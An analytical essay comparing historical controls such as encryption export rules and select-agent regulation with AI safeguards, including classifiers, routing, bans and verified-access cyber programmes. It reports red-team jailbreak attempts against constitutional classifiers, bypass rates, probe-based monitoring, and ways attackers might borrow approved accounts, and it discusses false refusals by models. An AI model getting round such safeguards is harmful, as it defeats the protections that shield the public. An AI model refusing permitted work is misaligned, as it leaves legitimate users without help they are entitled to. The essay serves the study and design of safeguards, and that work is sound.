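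### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed a licence to export products with strong encryption. In practice, to sell abroad without much trouble, a company had to limit its keys to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, while a 128-bit key has far too many to search. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a strong edition at home and a weak one abroad. Over the decade officials made exceptions for banks and allowed somewhat longer keys.

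The US government limited exports of encryption to keep foreign communications readable to American intelligence and police. Anyone abroad who cared about secrecy could easily get round the limits. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

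The limit had its greatest effect on ordinary customers, who used whatever encryption came with their software and had never tried to evade the restriction. Their protection was poor even at the time. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computer time, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley did it in three and a half hours.

Daniel Bernstein, another student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that source code is a form of speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. The appeal court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges. Before it did, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could now export most commercial products with keys of any length after a single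 technical review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying the government. The courts never settled the question, although Bernstein's success must have made the old rules harder to defend.

The rules continued to harm legitimate users 15 years after they ended. Manufacturers had built the weak "export-grade" ciphers that the government once required into web servers, and many servers still accepted them long after anyone needed to. In 2015 two groups of researchers each found a weakness that let an attacker who controlled part of a network force a modern connection to use this old standard and then break it. The first weakness affected more than a third of websites with trusted certificates, and breaking a server's key cost about $100 in rented computing. The second affected about 8% of the million most popular sites. A hospital engineer who ran a patient website might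 have spent a night that year removing the old ciphers.

A restriction that works by weakening a product needs a plan for removing the weakness afterwards. The encryption export rules had no such plan. When the government relaxed them in 2000, it allowed strong encryption but didn't require anyone to withdraw the weak kind.

### Papers about a dangerous virus

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals most often used in place of people in flu research. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials were to give the full versions to scientists and health authorities who needed them.

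That exemption was the weak part of the plan, because by the following spring the government still had no practical way to decide who should receive the details or to keep them from spreading further. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization favored full publication. In March, the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Kawaoka's appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board's first recommendation.

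No one knows how hard it would have been for an attacker to get the omitted details. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had seen the manuscripts. A skilled virologist also learned something from the conclusions alone, as the physicists at Livermore had from knowing that a bomb would work. The omitted details would have mattered most to people with less training, but those people would have found them hard to use.

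The dispute delayed some legitimate research for longer than it delayed the papers. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry, though it is hard to say whether anyone would have done so in the six months the papers were delayed.

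### Access to the pathogens themselves

The United States had started to control dangerous microbes some years earlier, after a case in May 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, telephoned a supplier of laboratory cultures and ordered three vials of plague bacteria. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that no law forbade him to have them, and that the authorities eventually had him convicted of wire fraud because he had used a false letterhead. The rules that followed required laboratories to register before sending or receiving "select agents", a list of microbes and toxins that could serve as weapons. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed a select agent and required background checks. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 400 facilities and 13,171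 people.

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases, but none of theft. One loss was confirmed in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. This is a good record, but there is no comparable figure from before the rules, and theft may have been very rare then too. Morse is not a neutral judge, because he co-chaired the committee that devised the original framework, but he admits that the rules' effect on terrorists is hard to determine.

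He also reports a serious objection to the rules. Many select agents live in soil or animals, where a person with some training in microbiology can isolate them. The rules protect best against microbes that no longer circulate, such as smallpox. They give limited protection against approved insiders, and the spores of 2001 apparently came from a federal laboratory. In 2012 the government responded to the complaints and the insider threat by imposing stricter security on the 13 agents it thought most dangerous, instead of treating all agents alike.

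The harm to legitimate work is better documented here than in any case so far. Dias and colleagues (2010), whose study Morse summarises, counted the research papers produced per million dollars of public funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
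|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. The effect of the controls was probably smaller, because research on the comparison organism also became more expensive. After adjusting for that, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

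Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for biodefence rose steeply after 2001, and a sudden increase may produce fewer papers per dollar regardless of regulation. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment laboratory work. The total number of papers on the two agents rose, but more of the scientists who entered the field soon left it, and international collaboration on anthrax declined.

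Surveys of the researchers were more mixed than the cost figures. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had to spend research money on security, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. But in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. Scientists will apparently tolerate a good deal of friction if they think it has a purpose.

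### Intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they extended these controls to tools for breaking into computers, largely because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. The new rules covered the systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software" and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They also exempted freely available information.

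Security researchers objected that this description covered their daily work. If the hospital's engineer discovered how to break into her server and wanted to send a demonstration to the manufacturer abroad, the demonstration could count as technology for developing intrusion software. She might then need a licence, and might have to wait for it while the server stayed vulnerable. The exemption for public information made this worse, because she could have published the flaw without a licence but not explained it privately to the one company able to fix it.

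When the American government proposed its version of the rules in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States brought the controls into force in 2022, with a further exemption for many legitimate exports.

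It is less clear whether the rules hindered the spyware companies they targeted. A spyware seller needed a licence, but its own government could grant one. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak revealed the firm's customers. For the first few years, then, the controls definitely hindered defenders, while their effect on spyware companies was uncertain. The 2017 exemptions reduced the burden on defenders but did not make the controls on spyware companies more effective. Because the exemptions cover an activity regardless of who carries it out, they are quicker to use than a scheme like today's verified access, but easier to abuse.

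### A control on materials

In all these cases, the benefit of the restriction is largely a guess, but prices and hospital records show what happened after one restriction in the American drug market. In mid-1995 the government cut off much of the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. A few distributors had dominated the trade in these chemicals, which made it an unusually good target.

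Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 US government effort to cut the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions approached their old levels after about 18 months.

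By the end of the year, someone watching only the price would have concluded that the intervention had failed, although hospitals were still treating fewer people. Such a shortage can keep reducing harm for some time after the market seems to have adapted. A developer could make the same mistake by judging a safeguard on one figure, such as the time an expert needs to defeat it.

The producers recovered by turning to substitute chemicals and to shipments diverted from distributors at home and abroad (*Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*). Later state laws limited the sale of cold medicines that contain an ingredient that can be used to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. But Mexico became the major supplier. *Methamphetamine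 Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites official figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. The laws also caused a small inconvenience to a very large number of people with colds, who found it harder to buy a medicine that worked for them.

Plutonium was a far more lasting obstacle than these chemicals because a country without any had to build a reactor to make it, while a drug producer only had to find another supplier. The effect of a control on materials depends on how scarce the material is and how good the substitutes are.

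### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the older controls restricted documents, which can't answer questions. If one of the physicists at Livermore misread a paper, the laboratory had made sure that no expert would correct him. A model can correct such mistakes, so it may, as Amodei fears, supply some of the know-how that used to require years of practice or a visit from someone who had it.

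How much tacit knowledge a model can supply differs between fields. Some of it is manual skill, and some never appeared in the texts models learn from. This fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models seemed to help novices with single steps but not with the whole sequence. Missing tacit knowledge is a much smaller obstacle on a computer, where a model can run its own code, see what fails and try again, as Claude Code could in the simulated attacks. The nuclear cases are therefore a fair guide to weapons that someone has to build in a workshop or grow in a laboratory, at least with the models tested so far, but a poor guide to cyberattacks.

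AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Fuchs could give Soviet engineers a description of the bomb but not the skill of the people who made it, and they spent years developing their own. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters also gets its skill, and needs only enough computing power to use it. Stealing a model is therefore more serious than stealing a blueprint. For the same reason, open-weight models offer an easy way around restrictions on hosted ones.

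Other differences favour the developer. The developer of a hosted model receives every request and can close an account, whereas the government in 1964 couldn't see who read about shock waves in a library or take the knowledge back. A developer can also correct its mistakes quickly. The Wassenaar countries took four years to exempt vulnerability disclosure, while Anthropic needed about two months to reduce the false refusals of Fable 5's biology classifier. A strict rule does less damage if someone can relax it within weeks, so a developer has more reason than a legislature to start with strict rules.

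That advantage comes with a loss of privacy that the older controls seldom imposed. To watch for misuse, a developer has to inspect what its customers ask, including a biologist's unpublished ideas and a hospital's unpatched security flaws. The select agent rules come closest, since they require background checks and track shipments, but an inspector who counts vials doesn't learn the scientist's ideas about them.

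People also have less protection against a bad decision by an AI developer. Bernstein could sue the State Department because the American constitution limits how the government may restrict speech, but it doesn't limit private companies in the same way. A researcher who thinks a model's refusal is unreasonable can complain to the developer or try a competitor, and neither has to give her a reason.

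### The six controls compared

| Control | What it restricted, and who was exempt | Cost of getting round it | How long it held | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design secrecy, from 1946 | All weapon design information; people with clearance exempt | About three person-years for a paper design by able physicists; far more for plutonium and practical skills | Still law; the ban on *The Progressive* lasted under seven months | Britain lost access to American results; otherwise unmeasured |
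| Encryption exports, 1990s | Strong encryption sold abroad; domestic use exempt, banks later | Almost nothing for anyone who looked for a foreign product or a printed copy | Until January 2000 | Weak protection for ordinary users, with flaws still present in 2015 |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Experimental details; officials never set up the planned exemption | Unknown | About six months | A year's pause in some flu research |
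| Select agents, from 1997 | Listed microbes and toxins; approved people and laboratories exempt | Some microbiology training for agents found in nature; very high for smallpox | Still in force, with no thefts reported in 2004–2010 | Cost per paper up about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola after allowing for the comparison organism, only partly because of the rules |
| Intrusion software, from 2013 | Tools and technology for creating and controlling intrusion software; public information exempt, disclosure and incident response from 2017 | A licence, which some governments readily granted | Still in force | Legal uncertainty for researchers, much reduced after 2017 |
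| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Bulk chemicals from a few distributors; lawful trade exempt | A search for new suppliers or substitute chemicals | Four months for price, about 18 for purity and hospital admissions | Unmeasured; later laws inconvenienced buyers of cold medicine |

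## Choosing the form of restriction

Most older controls restricted a piece of knowledge for everyone except a few people. The developer of a hosted model can choose among several kinds of restriction. The table lists six, ordered by how finely they distinguish between users.

| Form | What it acts on | Who bears the burden | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model's own tendency to answer | Anyone whose request sounds dangerous | The model declines harmless work, or helps an attacker |
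| Classifier | The text of requests and answers | Anyone who works close to a forbidden topic | A harmless answer breaks off or never starts; a missed attack goes unnoticed |
| Routing to a weaker model | Requests that a classifier has flagged | The same people, though each loses less | A poorer answer, which the user may take for the best available |
| Account ban | An account's behaviour over time | The account's owner | An honest customer loses the service, or a banned attacker returns |
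| Verified access | Identity and stated purpose | People who can't prove who they are, or can't wait | A qualified applicant gets nowhere, or an approved user does harm |
| Release to a small group | A list of chosen organisations | Everyone who is not on the list | Outsiders miss flaws they could have fixed, or a member leaks access |

Developers usually combine these forms. The hospital's engineer could pass an identity check and still run into a classifier.

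### Refusals that the model learns

Developers train models to refuse requests that people judge harmful. This needs no extra program when the model runs. But as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, the model has only the user's word for who is asking and why.

Trained refusals are also weak against people who set out to defeat them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model against thousands of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons. The model blocked 14% of the attempts with trained refusals alone and over 95% with classifiers added. The researchers designed these attempts to get past safeguards, so the model would probably refuse someone who simply asks far more often. Trained refusals may be enough to stop the impulsive people Miessler worries about.

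A blunter method, *unlearning*, tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model for every user. Wybitul cites research showing that a capability is hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many methods only hide the knowledge.

### Where to put a classifier's threshold

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks it. Some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, as the hospital's question shows, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

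In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 attacks and a million legitimate requests. At a low threshold, its classifier blocks 950 attacks and 5,000 legitimate requests. At a high threshold, it blocks 800 attacks and 500 legitimate requests. Raising the threshold therefore lets through 4,500 more legitimate requests and 150 more attacks, or 30 legitimate requests for each attack. The low threshold is better if an average missed attack does more harm than 30 false refusals. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while a more accurate classifier can reduce both.

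Sharma and colleagues limited false refusals first, then chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most test attacks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The limit was 5% on WildChat's single questions, and 5 added percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of questions for measuring excessive refusals. This method keeps a product usable but sets no limit on missed attacks. Anthropic set the opposite priority for biology when it launched Fable 5.

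### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that a model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The permitted topics included explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden ones included purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a *red team*, a group of people who try to defeat a safeguard. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to offer to the public.

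An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The paper's abstract reports these figures alongside the red team's hours, but the red team never attacked this version, which covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of topics, false refusals rose to about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

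A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the classifiers much cheaper. Their system judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless until someone sees the question. It also screens in two stages. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, checks everything at almost no extra cost. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier, and for that traffic the system combined their scores:

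final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The probe can have a low threshold because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages, starting with a fast check of the topic.

The table shows figures for the older system and the three that Cunningham and colleagues built. A bypass counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

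| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses per million red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, judging requests and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

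The red team made about 198,000 attempts on the last system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions.

The newest system uses far less computation than the older one. If the older system added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the newest adds less than 1%. By Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% with the older system to 0.05% with the newest. That is a smaller fall than their comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The gain in strength is uncertain because the red team found one serious bypass in the newest system, and at the previous system's rate the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two.

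An average over all traffic also hides who gets refused. A refusal rate of 0.05% is five requests in 10,000. Even if one of the five came from an attacker, the other four would be legitimate, and many such requests would probably come from chemists and biologists. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

Users notice false refusals quickly, but a developer may never learn of a missed attack. Even an accurate classifier can also fail if engineers deploy it incorrectly, which caused one apparent success in the 2025 test. A red team therefore needs to test the complete service as customers will use it.

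### Weaker answers and closed accounts

A developer can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. OpenAI does this with some cybersecurity requests and may show the user a message about it. A false alarm is then less disruptive for a legitimate user, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests. But an attacker also gets an answer. Routing works only if the weaker model adds little to what the attacker could already do, and the developer has to check this again whenever it upgrades that model.

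A poor answer can do more damage than a refusal. If the hospital's engineer receives a confident but wrong answer about her server, she may leave it running, whereas after a refusal she would ask a colleague. A developer that reroutes requests should tell the user every time.

Banning an account leaves everyone else free to ask about the topic. It also lets the developer act on a pattern of requests, since a month of them can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. Because that evidence takes time to accumulate, bans work better against a long weapons project than against a cyberattack that an agent completes within an hour. A banned attacker can also open a new account unless the developer checks identities.

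Fear of a ban can deter honest users too. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user worried that they could lose their account for asking ChatGPT anything related to security. A developer's count of refusals won't include the questions that such users stop asking.

### Verified access in cybersecurity

The forms so far have little reliable information about who the user is, and verified access asks for it directly.

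OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Botcrawl, a technology site, reported that users in the highest tiers could request GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version that refused less security work, and that OpenAI hoped to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At first only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers received the model, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

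In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results on requests for advanced offensive work. The general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%. Passing Blue's checks therefore gained an applicant almost nothing for offensive work, though the test provides little evidence of Blue's value for defensive work.

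The difference in access between the tiers has since grown. The public version of GPT‑6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. By late November, OpenAI was relaxing those refusals only inside organisations with Red approval, and for the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra it required Red access itself. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't accept applications for Red from individuals, though it has made some exceptions.

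Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sorts people by the work they do more than by the model they use. Before October it had a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

- *Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real.
- *Red Team Access* covers authorised break-ins and the development of exploits.
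- *Specialized Access* covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks.

No tier permits uses such as extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference. An independent researcher can get looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, within the limits of Defense Access, but not on OpenAI's.

The terms below were in force around the start of December 2026.

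| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence and security requirements | Stated waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | For individuals, a paid plan, a hardware security key and an identity check; for organisations, details of their security work and intended use | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | None |
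| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check, a description of the work and multi-factor login | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of the team's competence, background checks and company-controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | As for Red Team Access, plus authority to test critical systems and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks | No target |

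Anthropic and OpenAI differ on data retention. Anthropic requires it so that it can look for misuse. It exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and only for their internal work. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. These terms are looser than those of its earlier application form, the *Cyber Use Case*, which excluded every customer with *zero data retention*. Under that arrangement, the developer does not keep the customer's requests. OpenAI treats retention separately, so approval for Daybreak neither grants nor removes zero data retention. For GPT‑6 Cyber, it requires customers with zero data retention to set up an additional safety process.

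Letting a developer keep records is a real drawback for a hospital with unpatched flaws, but without them the developer has little chance of noticing that an approved user has started to do harm.

### What an applicant goes through

Suppose the hospital's engineer applies to OpenAI on the night she reads about the flaw. OpenAI's steps for individuals require a paid plan and at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, which she must buy before continuing if she doesn't own one. Enrolling signs her out of all her devices and turns off password login, and if she later loses both her keys and her recovery codes, she may lose the account permanently. After enrolling, she must prove her identity and register the key for Daybreak. None of this guarantees approval, and OpenAI doesn't say how long she would wait.

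If the hospital manages her account, the hospital has to apply as an organisation. An administrator submits the application and, after approval, turns on her access, which is off by default.

Anthropic would check the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. If she applied alone, it would check photo identification such as a passport, perhaps with a live selfie. It aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days. She would probably get no help from either company tonight, but if she applied now, she would be ready for the next flaw. Meanwhile, Anthropic's public models can help her assess alerts and patch known problems.

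Red Team Access takes much more preparation. An in-house team has to document the organisation's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance. It also needs certified members, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. An established testing firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw.

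A rejected applicant learns little about the reason. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some people's Blue access through a technical error, then asked them to reapply with no promise of approval. An applicant in another thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, passed the identity check but was still turned away, though Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. Alenezi, a certified bug hunter, describes repeated failures with a national identity card and a passport in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*. People go to a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these posts can't show how common the problem is. By contrast, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic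 approved that afternoon.

### Release to a small group

A developer that doesn't trust any general application process can choose recipients one by one. OpenAI does this with GPT‑6 Cyber, which even Red customers can use only after separate approval and only from internet addresses on an approved list. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set", so the restriction applies to the task as well as the customer. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors the model more closely when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

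Anthropic's Specialized Access works similarly. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier programme that gave access to Mythos models, join the tier without new approval for current models.

A limited release makes most sense as a head start for a few capable teams to fix widely used software before more people get the model. A hospital without access still benefits when, for example, Mozilla patches Firefox. But it gains nothing for software that only hospitals use, unless a team with access examines it. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody knows which flaws the excluded teams would have found.

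The burden also depends on how soon the developer widens access. Anthropic has opened Mythos to individuals who pass the checks for Defense Access, though with tighter safeguards than in the higher tiers. OpenAI has opened GPT‑5.6 Cyber to all Red customers but limits GPT‑6 Cyber to a few.

### Matching credentials to answers

Biologists have gained less from verified access. Anthropic's programme keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier, so a virologist can't get a block lifted by proving who she is. Google DeepMind was still planning trusted access to Gemini for British biosecurity work when Hindustan Times reported on it.

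Wybitul proposes a finer system, with biology as his main example. Experts would divide a field into categories of knowledge and decide which credential each one requires. Anyone could read basic biology. Users who had proved their identity could read gene-editing protocols, while questions about the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. When the model produced an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user held the right credential. If not, it could refuse and name the missing credential. If the category was unclear, it could keep a detailed record and review the answer before sending it.

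Existing programmes approve a person for a broad kind of work. Wybitul's system would give a vaccine researcher access to one part of virology without opening the rest. It would also refuse ambiguous questions by default, which would make it harder to assemble a dangerous project from questions that each look innocent.

He estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of requests would require a check. That average has the same weakness as classifier refusal rates, since nearly all the friction would fall on people who work with pathogens.

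Wybitul argues that such a system would be a strict improvement for legitimate users if it required credentials only for answers that a model now refuses to everyone. These users could verify themselves or accept the refusal they already get. But the system could make the model less safe, because opening a forbidden category to certificate holders also opens it to any of them who intend harm. Strict requirements can make that risk small but can't eliminate it.

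The proposal has several gaps, most of which Wybitul acknowledges:

- Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors as well as weapons, so experts can sometimes separate the parts, but nobody has shown that they can do this throughout biology.
- Classifiers would have to recognise many categories instead of deciding only whether to block, and no one has tested them on this task.
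- The records would link named people to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.
- Many countries don't issue the certificates that the system would ask for.

He also suggests storing each category's knowledge in a separate part of the model, which would switch on only when an answer needed it. The system could then check the user's credentials whenever that part became active, and anyone who kept it switched off to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge too. The idea is still only theoretical, but if it worked, the system would no longer depend on a classifier that may be less capable than the model it monitors.

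### Objections to checking identities

An attacker who can't pass the checks may steal or borrow the account of someone who has passed them. Hardware keys make theft harder because a stolen password is no longer enough to sign in. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and is phasing out long-lived *API keys*, the codes that programs use to log in. These measures are much less effective when users share access willingly, since an approved user can sign in and type a friend's request, which only monitoring is likely to catch.

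Small firms and independent researchers have a stronger complaint. Anthropic offers a separate route for testing firms without a recognised accreditation, but it requires a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of their work. A consultant who works alone can't meet those terms, however skilled she is. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. How strong their complaint is depends on how close open-weight models come to the restricted ones. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, but credits don't help researchers who are ineligible for access.

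The exclusion also affects these firms' clients. A small hospital without security staff relies on outside consultants, but OpenAI doesn't let approved customers extend Daybreak to clients. It directs such work to a separate partner programme. Anthropic permits client work only after it approves each service, and approval takes about a week.

People in some countries can't apply for Daybreak because OpenAI doesn't offer it there. Anthropic explained in October that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capability or compel the organisation to give access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital can't change its country's laws. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand where certificates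 don't exist. That would help a researcher who lacks the right document, but not one whose government the developer distrusts.

A more general objection is that private companies now decide who may do advanced security work with the best tools. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours prominent organisations over obscure ones that may be just as safe. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which brings in a public authority but also gives American officials a say over whether a foreign power company can test its own grid with the model.

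Developers could reduce this discretion by relying more on outside professional bodies, as Anthropic already does when it accepts testing accreditations. They could also let an independent reviewer hear appeals. Fully explaining rejections to applicants might teach attackers how to pass next time, but a reviewer could see the reasons without publishing them.

The hardest objection to identity checks is that they reveal little about intent. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Wybitul expects simple identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. The friction they add is therefore a greater risk of being caught. That should discourage a criminal who wants to stay free and spend the money, but it may do little against someone who expects to die in the attack or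 who, like Ivins, has a legitimate reason to hold the credential.

A credential should therefore relax only the safeguards that block a person's work. If the hospital gets approval for incident response, the engineer can find out tonight whether her server is vulnerable. Someone who steals her account should still be unable to use it to write an attack on a power grid.

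## Measuring the friction a safeguard adds

The friction a safeguard adds depends on the attacker's skill and how many times they can try. A developer may report that experts needed seven hours to bypass its safeguard, or that the safeguard blocks 95% of attacks, but the experts may be far more skilled than a particular attacker, and someone who can keep trying needs to get through only once. People who test safes and computer systems have dealt with similar problems for decades.

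### How older fields rate resistance

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) borrowed the idea of a *work factor* from physical security. A safeguard's work factor is the effort needed to get around it, which a designer should compare with the resources of the likely attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Such a password can be adequate against a person who types one guess every five seconds, and so needs about 26 days to try them all, but it is useless against a computer that tests a million guesses a second and finishes in less than half a second.

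Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that designers often can't calculate a work factor. Attackers may defeat a system by finding a mistake in it instead of trying every possibility, and it is very hard to predict how long that will take. AI developers have the same problem because a classifier has no fixed number of keys to try, so they have to let people attack it and measure how long they need.

Safes get their ratings this way. Under UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, professional testers study a safe's design and then attack a sample with the tools a burglar might bring. The safe earns the rating TL-15 if they can't open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole within 15 minutes, using ordinary hand and power tools. TL-30 requires 30 minutes, and higher ratings add cutting torches and explosives. The clock measures *net working time*, stopping whenever the testers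 rest or change tools. A burglar would normally take longer, so the rating is deliberately cautious.

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, an evaluator scores an attack on five factors, one of which is time, and adds up the points.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
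| Expertise | 0 for a layperson | 8 for experts in several fields |
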